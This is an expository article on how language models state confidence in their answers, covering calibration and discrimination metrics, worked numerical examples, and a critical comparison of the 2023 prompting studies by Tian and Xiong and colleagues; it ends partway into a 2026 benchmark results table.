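# Stated Confidence in Language Models and What It Shows About Self-Knowledge

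## What a stated confidence is and how it is scored

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a language model gives for how likely its answer is to be correct, such as "90%", "fairly sure" or "I'm guessing". Many papers call it verbalised or verbal confidence. It is useful in practice because people reading a chatbot's answer usually see only text, and they can use a trustworthy "60%" as a reason to check it. Researchers also use stated confidence to study whether language models have anything like the self-knowledge of people, who often know which of their own answers may be wrong. To score it, they collect many answers with the confidence attached to each, mark every answer right or wrong, and compute how well the confidence agrees with the marks.

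### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". A model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.

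Developers first train a model to predict the next token in billions of words of text. They then train this base model further to follow instructions. Most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They collect people's judgements about which replies are better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

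Next-token training penalises a model when its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, but preference judgements carry no such penalty. In one preference pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, someone asks what malaria is. The preferred reply quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests that people's dislike of hedged replies may explain why models seldom express doubt. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. An answer's probability matched its chance of being right more closely in the base version and the version tuned only on instructions than in the version trained further on preferences, where the mismatch was large.

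### Three signals of confidence

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that a model replies "Canberra". There are three common ways to get a confidence for that reply. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. A researcher adds "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" and the model writes "90%". The model produces this stated confidence the same way it produces the answer, by computing probabilities for the next token and sampling from them. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the number depends on whatever led the model to its answer. The number does depend on how the researcher asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models of the Qwen2.5 family for a number from 0 to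 100, and separately for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean that they put the answers in the same order.

The second signal is the answer probability. If the model splits the city's name into "Can" and "berra", and gives the first piece 0.62 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.98, then the answer has a probability of 0.62 × 0.98, or about 0.61. In general, for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

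$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the answer probability is the only signal that exists without anyone having to elicit or interpret it. This probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so it is small for long answers simply because they are long. Many studies correct for this by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Researchers also have to decide which tokens in a full sentence count as the answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the summed probabilities of "True" and "False". P(True) also uses token probabilities, but they are the probabilities of a verdict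 on the answer, not of the answer itself.

The third signal, consistency, requires only asking the same question repeatedly. If a researcher asks ten times and the model answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, the consistency of "Canberra" is 0.7. This count includes variants such as "It's Canberra", whereas the 0.61 applied to one exact wording. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that the measure also assumes the spread of sampled answers reflects the model's uncertainty about the world, when it could reflect the randomness of sampling. At a low enough temperature, nearly all the samples agree, though the model has learned nothing new about Australia. Matta and colleagues drew 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and Ghosh and colleagues drew 10 at 0.8, so a consistency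 of 0.7 does not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

In the example, the three signals are 0.9, 0.61 and 0.7 for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating such signals as interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. They also observe that stated confidence depends both on whether the model carries information about its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that information into words accurately. A bad score could come from a failure at either stage.

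### Calibration and discrimination

A set of confidences is calibrated if 80% of the answers given at 80% are right, 60% of those given at 60% are right, and so on. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the numbers are too high or too low overall. Psychologists who study confidence in people make a similar distinction. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) use "metacognitive bias" for a general tendency towards high or low ratings, and "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

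Research on language models mostly uses three scores. For each answer $i$, all three require a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $z_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers $n_b$:

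$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Zero is the best value. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and mark, so that here too lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that you win. Writing $c^{+}$ for the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ for that of the wrong one, and counting a tie as half a win,

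$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. Model A gives 80% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% for its eight right answers and 85% for its two wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 8 right answers | 80% | 95% |
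| Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | 80% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.147 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. With bins 0.1 wide, model B's right answers fall into one bin with a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, and its wrong answers fall into another with a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21. In all 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from model B, the right answer has the higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.7225) / 10, or about 0.147.

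Model A's stated confidence is more useful for estimating how many of the ten answers are correct, but model B's is more useful for deciding which ones to check, because even a simple rule like "review anything below 90%" catches both errors.

### What each score misses

Model A has the best possible ECE, but its stated confidence gives no information about any particular answer. Matta and colleagues note that a forecaster that always outputs the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish questions the model answers reliably from those it answers by luck. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. ECE also depends on the choice of questions. Scoring model A on only the two questions it got wrong raises its ECE from 0 to 0.8.

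ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If the bins are 0.2 wide instead of 0.1, model B's ten answers all fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.8, so its ECE drops from 0.21 to 0.13 even though no answer has changed. In an example with real data, Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and the ECE of its confidence was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

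The Brier score has no bins to choose and responds to both properties, which is its strength, but one number then has to stand for two things. Models A and B could hardly be less alike, and their Brier scores differ by 0.0135. A decomposition that Fleming and Lau take from the forecasting literature pulls the parts apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{z}(1-\bar{z}) + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}.$$

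Here $\bar{z}$ is the overall accuracy. The calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, averaged over answers. Resolution is the squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, averaged the same way. The sum is 0.16 + 0 − 0 for model A and 0.16 + 0.1465 − 0.16 for model B. Model B's resolution is the highest possible with eight right answers out of ten, but its poor calibration cancels most of the gain.

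Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the same contrast in 842 test questions for which they had all three of their signals. The models answered 28% of them correctly. After a rescaling step, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had lower resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The stated numbers stayed close to the overall accuracy, much as model A's do. Someone comparing only ECE would have chosen the less informative signal.

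AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If model B said 45% where it said 95% and 35% where it said 85%, its AUROC would still be 1, even though the answers it gave 45% would all be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores what the numbers mean. That holds for a user who reads one number at a time, but a developer with some marked answers can repair model B by relabelling its two levels of confidence. Relabelling can't help model A separate right answers from wrong ones, because it has only one level.

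ECE and Brier scores also depend on accuracy, which makes it harder to compare the calibration of models of different ability. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy $a$ is no higher than $q$, its ECE is $q - a$, which falls as accuracy rises. Its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$, which also falls as accuracy rises if $q$ is above one half. With $q$ at 0.95, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.35 and a Brier score of 0.36, while one that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.09. The second model looks far better calibrated, although both state 95% confidence in every answer. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, differences in ECE correlated with differences in accuracy at −0.67. When Yang and colleagues controlled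 for accuracy, for instance by keeping only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

AUROC also depends on ability. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will seem more metacognitively sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. At the extreme, someone who guesses at random between two options is right only by chance, so their confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists devised the measure meta-d' to account for task performance.

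Finally, all three scores evaluate answers one at a time, so they don't measure whether the confidences are consistent with each other. If a question has a single correct answer, the probabilities of the rival answers should add up to 1. Matta and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from one Qwen reasoning model, had the model state its confidence in each answer, and added up the confidences for answers that differed in meaning. The totals differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. A model that was nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers would be off by about that much.

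### First-order and second-order processes

The scores compare confidence with correctness, whereas self-knowledge concerns where the confidence comes from. To describe this, researchers borrow a distinction from the study of the human mind. A first-order process does a task and produces the answer, and a second-order process monitors or evaluates the first-order process or its result. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) illustrate the distinction with a quiz in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. When a contestant hears a question, a first-order process finds the answer, "Canberra", and a second-order process produces the feeling of being sure of it or the suspicion that it might be Sydney. Ji-An and colleagues write that the two processes rely on distinct neural mechanisms in the human brain.

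Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using what the monitoring reveals, as when a quiz contestant passes on a question because they are unsure of the answer. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a loop of monitoring and control. It also reports that there is no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and that some papers apply the word to any system that rereads and revises its own output. Steyvers and Peters are cautious about applying the human account to language models. On the usual view, a person's confidence rests on a separate reassessment of the internal states that led to the answer, and a language model may not make such a reassessment unless it is designed or prompted to.

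Model B's perfect AUROC would fit a second-order process that checks each answer and detects the weak ones. It would fit equally well if the computation that produced the answer also set the confidence, or if the confidence dropped whenever a question looked obscure, which an outsider could notice too. Ji-An and colleagues argue that studies of verbal reports make it hard to distinguish first-order computation from second-order monitoring. If they are right, it is unclear what a good score shows about a model's knowledge of itself.

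## The first prompting experiments, by Tian and by Xiong and their colleagues

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for the verbal reports that Ji-An and colleagues criticise. Both groups gave chat models questions, asked how sure the models were, and scored the replies. Earlier researchers had mostly used other methods. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state its confidence, and Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Someone using a commercial chatbot could do neither, because the company's interface often returned only text.

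Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that the confidence a chat model states is usually better calibrated than the probability it assigns to its answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023; ICLR 2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported that models are highly overconfident and that their stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do.

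### Stated confidence against repeated sampling

RLHF can create a mismatch between a model's answer probabilities and its accuracy. Tian and colleagues confirmed this with Llama 2 70B, whose chat version generally had worse-calibrated answer probabilities than the base model. They wanted to know whether chat models could make up for this by stating their confidence in the text of their replies.

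Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat on three sets of factual questions: 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. A language model marked each answer by judging whether it meant the same as the reference answer. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's marks differed too often from a human marker's, so GPT-4 marked that set.

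They needed each model's answer probability for comparison, but many of the companies did not release token probabilities. So they asked each question ten times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as that answer's probability.

The simplest of their prompts requested a best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in one reply. Other versions requested two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability then counted as the model's answer. In the two-stage versions the model gave its guess first and its probability in a second turn of the conversation. The results for GPT-3.5 show how much these choices matter:

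| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA: ECE / AUC | SciQ: ECE / AUC | TruthfulQA: ECE / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability from ten samples | 0.140 / 0.869 | 0.256 / 0.752 | 0.451 / 0.418 |
| One guess, one stage | 0.068 / 0.879 | 0.234 / 0.744 | 0.389 / 0.545 |
| One guess, two stages | 0.131 / 0.855 | 0.340 / 0.677 | 0.431 / 0.483 |
| Four guesses, one stage | 0.054 / 0.896 | 0.065 / 0.763 | 0.203 / 0.455 |

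Asking for four guesses in one reply gave an ECE less than half that of sampling on every dataset. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider that another answer might be right. Another, simpler explanation is that a model dividing its confidence among four guesses will tend to give the top one a lower number. If the numbers were too high to begin with, lowering all of them improves ECE even when the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

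AUC here means the area under a curve of selective accuracy, which is different from the AUROC of the previous section. Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those the model is most confident in, and AUC averages it over every share of answers that one could keep. Model B from the previous section, which gave all eight of its right answers more confidence than its two wrong ones, would have an AUC of about 0.97. Model A, which gave every answer 80%, would have 0.8, its plain accuracy. So a high AUC can come mostly from getting questions right, and the difference in AUC between perfect ordering and no ordering can be small.

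Even allowing for that narrow range, GPT-3.5's AUC changed little. Between sampling and four stated guesses, it rose from 0.869 to 0.896 on TriviaQA, from 0.752 to 0.763 on SciQ and from 0.418 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, going from one guess to four improved the ECE from 0.389 to 0.203 but worsened the AUC from 0.545 to 0.455. Tian and colleagues also computed the Brier score after temperature scaling, which applies one fitted adjustment to all of a method's confidences. On TriviaQA it was 0.142 for sampling and 0.144 for four guesses, so most of what GPT-3.5 gained on those questions was a better overall level of confidence. GPT-4's AUC rose more on TruthfulQA, from 0.462 with sampling to 0.619 with four guesses, but hardly changed on the other two datasets.

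The difference between one stage and two is harder to explain. Asking for the probability in a second turn nearly doubled the ECE of a single guess on TriviaQA, and on SciQ it left stated confidence worse calibrated than sampling. In both versions the model writes its guess before its probability, so it has much the same material to evaluate. If the probability reflected a stable internal assessment, asking for it in a separate turn should not matter this much. Tian and colleagues list this sensitivity among their open questions.

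They also tried asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering, which did not noticeably improve calibration, and asking it to express confidence in phrases instead of numbers. The model chose from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted its choice into a probability using either a social media survey of what 123 people took such phrases to mean or the model's own record. For example, if answers marked "likely" were right 60% of the time on a separate set of questions, "likely" became 0.6. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.306 with the survey values and 0.125 with the values from its record, which was lower than with any numerical prompt. The same kind of relabelling would have fixed model B's calibration. The good calibration here is therefore partly a result of the researchers' conversion.

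Both GPT models chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, so their confidence depended on something about the questions. The models may have been responding to their own uncertainty. But TruthfulQA's questions are designed to trick people, and a reader with no access to the models could also recognise many of them as risky.

### The exceptions, and a rough baseline

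Not every model did better by stating its confidence. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, stating confidence in four guesses gave an ECE of 0.075, against 0.074 for sampling, and lowered AUC from 0.915 to 0.814. AUC also fell on SciQ, from 0.786 to 0.667, and on TruthfulQA, from 0.418 to 0.377. With a single guess, stated confidence had a higher ECE than sampling on both of those datasets. Claude 2 did much better, with an ECE on SciQ of 0.048 for four guesses, against 0.181 for sampling. Llama 2 Chat fell in between, as four guesses improved its ECE on all three datasets but lowered its AUC on two. Tian and colleagues could not say what makes one model better at this than another, partly because the companies had published so little about how they trained their models.

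The baseline is also somewhat suspect. The paper estimates a model's conditional probability from ten samples, and picking the most common answer pushes the estimate up. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the more frequent one will appear about 6.2 times in ten samples on average, so the method will put the model's confidence at about 0.62 instead of 0.5. However, Tian and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 test with twenty samples and saw no meaningful improvement in calibration, which suggests that this error is small compared with the real miscalibration.

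A further problem is that Tian and colleagues sampled the two Claude models at the default setting, which at each step considers only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.7. If a single token has a probability above 0.7, the model always picks it. An answer made up of such tokens would appear in all ten samples and score 1.0, whatever its true probability. The comparison for these models is therefore with the answers users would see, not the probabilities the network computed.

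### Five ways of asking

Xiong and colleagues treated the stated number as one part of a larger procedure. A researcher chooses a prompt, decides how many replies to collect and how to vary them, and picks a rule for combining the replies into one confidence. Tian and colleagues' request for several guesses is a case of this procedure in which the model gives all its guesses in a single reply, so there is no real combining to do.

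Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna (a 13-billion-parameter model built on the first LLaMA) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Tian and colleagues had tested factual recall, but Xiong's group used eight datasets that mostly require some reasoning: two of school-level arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), two of common sense questions (StrategyQA and a set about sports), one on working out dates, one on counting objects, and two of exam questions, in professional law and business ethics.

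The plain prompt requested an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. One of their examples is a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, to which the model replied "3, 85%". All the prompts came with a note that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. There were four alternatives to the plain version:

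- In the step-by-step prompt (chain of thought), the model writes out its reasoning before it gives the answer and the confidence. The hope was that a better grasp of the problem would bring a better grasp of one's own certainty.
- The multi-step prompt also produces reasoning, but the model attaches a confidence to each step, and the researcher multiplies them. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. This treats the steps as independent and assumes that one bad step ruins the answer.
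- Self-probing uses two separate chats. The model answers in one, and in the other it sees the question with a "possible answer" and judges how likely that answer is to be correct. Xiong and colleagues reasoned that people find mistakes more easily in other people's work than in their own.
- The several-guesses prompt is the one from Tian and colleagues.

In self-probing, the second chat contains only the text of the answer, not the computation that produced it. A good score there would show that the model is a good judge of answers, but this wouldn't require self-knowledge, since another model could do the same job with the same text. On GPT-4, self-probing had the most consistent advantage over the plain prompt, while on GPT-3.5 the several-guesses prompt did better. No prompt was best on every dataset and model.

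### High, round numbers

With the plain prompt, nearly all the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Accuracy was far lower. The average ECE over the eight datasets was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. The average AUROC was 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.551 for GPT-3.5, barely above chance, and 0.627 for GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues interpreted these results as improvement with capability, which seems fair for AUROC. The fall in ECE is weaker evidence because, as Yang and colleagues showed, a model that keeps outputting 90% confidence will have a lower ECE simply by getting more questions right.

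The step-by-step prompt did roughly that to GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Written reasoning raised the share of problems the model solved from 28% to 80.3% and lowered its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence fell only from about 94% to about 90%, so ECE improved mainly because accuracy rose. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

In the extreme case, GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was necessarily 0.5 because identical confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With the plain prompt, the same model had a much worse ECE on the same dataset, 0.31, but an AUROC of 0.81.

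Xiong and colleagues suggest that models tend to give multiples of five between 80 and 100 because they imitate the way people talk about confidence. They cite *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which examined expressions of certainty in training text and in prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that on question-and-answer websites, hedged phrases tend to appear with answers and confident phrases with questions. GPT-3 was right 42% of the time when they began its answer to a trivia question with "I'm certain it's", and 56% of the time when they began it with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". They concluded that models may be mimicking the language in their training text rather than expressing real uncertainty.

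The suggestion is plausible, but similarity between the numbers models and people write does not establish its cause. Rounding alone shows little, since a person with excellent insight into their own memory would also say 85% and not 86.3%. One small result in the same paper also fits the suggestion poorly. Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" and found minimal differences in the numbers it gave (the ECE was 0.274 for the confident version and 0.281 for the cautious one). One might expect a model that picked up its confidence from human speakers to sound less sure when playing a cautious one.

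Later work has documented the habit better and made the explanation a little easier to test. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that in six newer models, including GPT-5.2, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all stated confidences. When they changed the scale to 0–73, multiples of five still made up 71% to 83% of the replies, though they are only about a fifth of the available numbers.

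In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training examples that influence stated confidence, using models whose developers have published their training data. They obtained each confidence with a two-stage prompt modelled on the one from Tian and colleagues. For every answer, they then retrieved training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and others that shared words with the request for a confidence and the number stated. They estimated each example's influence on the stated number by comparing how training on the example would change the model with how training on the number would change it. In OLMo2-13B, examples about the subject had more influence than examples about confidence in general in only 0.78 comparisons for each one in which they had less. In two smaller OLMo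 models, the subject examples more often had the greater influence, with ratios of 1.42 and 1.16. Xia and colleagues matched examples by shared words and used at most ten of each kind from each body of training text, so they will have missed relevant texts that used different words. Their result supports the imitation account for one of the three models.

### Asking several times

Because the prompts did so little to improve discrimination, Xiong and colleagues turned to collecting several replies to each question. They varied the replies by repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, rewording the question, or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. The hints are based on the idea that people who are sure of an answer are less likely to waver under pressure.

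The simplest way to combine the replies is the consistency measure described earlier. For an answer $\tilde{Y}$ and $M$ sampled answers $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$,

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when a sample agrees with the answer and 0 when it does not. On GSM8K, five step-by-step replies from GPT-3.5 raised AUROC from 0.548, for the number stated in a single reply, to 0.927. That is a change from near-guessing to something a user could rely on to find errors, and it makes no use of the stated numbers.

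The gain was much smaller elsewhere. AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.790 on business ethics and from 0.522 to 0.656 on law, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, where the ECE became slightly worse (0.233 against 0.220). The average AUROC over five datasets rose from 0.564 to 0.730. Xiong and colleagues explain that right answers tend to recur while wrong ones vary. Arithmetic problems can go wrong in many ways, so two faulty derivations seldom end at the same number. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so any two wrong answers to a question are the same, which may be why counting agreement helped so little there. The group tried up to thirteen samples and found that adding more helped, but the improvement became marginal as the number grew.

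### Do the stated numbers add anything?

With five replies, consistency can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Xiong and colleagues hoped that stated confidence would fill in the detail, and weighted each reply by the confidence $C_i$ that came with it:

$$C_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}.$$

Suppose three of five replies are "Canberra", with confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, and two are "Sydney", at 70% and 60%. The consistency of "Canberra" is 0.6, and the weighted version is 270/400, or 0.675. If all the confidences are equal, the two formulas give the same result. If they all lie between 80% and 100%, the results are close, and the weighted version for a three-to-two split is always between about 0.55 and 0.65.

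Another rule, Pair-Rank, works with the several-guesses prompt. It finds the answer probabilities, adding up to 1, that make the observed orderings of guesses across the replies most likely. In this calculation, answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$, where $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the probabilities of the two answers. The motive was that a model's ranking of two answers might be more trustworthy than the number it attaches to either.

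Xiong and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-4 with six datasets. They concluded that bringing stated confidence into the combination beats consistency alone, with Pair-Rank best for calibration and the weighted average best for discrimination. The averages of their own results bear out only part of this:

| GPT-4, several-guesses prompt | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | Mean AUROC without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
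| Consistency | 0.120 | 0.669 | 0.634 |
| Weighted average | 0.115 | 0.669 | 0.721 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.651 |

The weighted average had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets, but on GSM8K it scored 0.410, worse than chance, while consistency scored 0.844. Across all six datasets, the two are level and Pair-Rank is slightly ahead of both. (The paper gives the weighted average's mean ECE as 0.148, but the six values it lists average 0.115.) The weighted average may well be the better choice for some tasks, but the case for it depends on leaving out GSM8K.

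Pair-Rank has the best calibration, but the figure of 0.028 that Xiong and colleagues quote for it comes from the sports questions alone, and the mean is 0.069. More important for self-knowledge, its formula uses only the order of the guesses and no stated confidence, so its success is not evidence that the stated numbers helped. Better evidence comes from an appendix, where the group applied the weighted average to GPT-3.5's step-by-step replies on five datasets. Compared with plain consistency, the mean ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.148 and the mean AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.745. The stated numbers seem to carry a little information that the count of agreeing answers lacks.

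### Why one paper sounds hopeful and the other does not

The two studies report similar calibration errors for GPT-4 on the simplest version of the task, in which the model gives one guess with one confidence number. In the study by Tian and colleagues, its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA, 0.201 on SciQ and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, an average of 0.192. Xiong and colleagues' average was 0.180. The match is partly luck, because the questions differ and the two groups may not have computed quite the same thing: Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error. Still, these figures don't suggest that one group found a well-calibrated model and the other a badly calibrated one.

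The two groups judged stated confidence by different standards. Tian and colleagues compared it with the sampled answer probabilities of models that RLHF had made overconfident, and it usually did better. Xiong and colleagues judged it by what a user would want, an ECE near zero and an AUROC well above 0.5, and it fell short. An ECE of 0.203 on TruthfulQA, for example, is much better than 0.451 but still poor.

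The two papers' choice of scores widened the gap between their findings. Tian and colleagues' main result, that stated confidence often halves the calibration error, is about ECE, which prompting can change a lot by lowering the stated confidences or raising accuracy. Neither change affects AUROC, which Xiong and colleagues emphasized, unless the order of the confidences also changes. Tian and colleagues' AUC does depend on that order, and GPT-3.5 improved very little on it, as Xiong and colleagues would have predicted.

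The tasks also differed. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, and it can give its best guess in a few words. An arithmetic problem has to be worked out, and a prompt that forbids this makes the answers less accurate. GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the GSM8K problems when it had to give several guesses immediately, compared with 80.3% when it could reason first. The prompt that had greatly improved calibration on trivia questions was nearly useless for solving arithmetic problems. Tian and colleagues had warned that their findings might not carry over to reasoning.

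The most striking difference is in how the two papers treat sampled answers. Tian and colleagues use the share of ten replies that give the same answer as the model's probability, and find that stated confidence does better. Xiong and colleagues compute the same share from five replies, call it consistency, and recommend it over a single stated number. This measure did badly on TruthfulQA, where a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten replies, and very well on GSM8K, where faulty derivations lead to different answers. How well stated confidence compares with this measure depends a great deal on whether the errors in a dataset tend to repeat.

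Both findings appear in one set of results from Xiong and colleagues. Averaged over five datasets, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.178 when it stated several guesses with confidences in a single reply, and 0.187 when confidence was measured by the consistency of five step-by-step replies. The order reverses for AUROC, which was 0.652 for stated confidence and 0.730 for consistency. Stated confidence's lead in ECE is uncertain, because an appendix table in the same paper lists higher errors for the several-guesses prompt on two of the datasets, which would raise its average to 0.246. Consistency leads in AUROC with either set of figures.

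## How well the stated confidence of current models matches their accuracy

Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover the successors of the models that the groups of Tian and Xiong tested in 2023, including models that write out long reasoning before answering. Stated confidence is still too high on average, but the size and even the direction of the error depend heavily on the questions, so the same model can look well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on another.

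### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that models could not have seen them in training. Each of four categories has 50 questions:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone flips a mug with a hole in the bottom
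- precise arithmetic, in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The prompt was to give a letter from A to D and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was correct. It included a note that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Every model took the test three times. One human volunteer took it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

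| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
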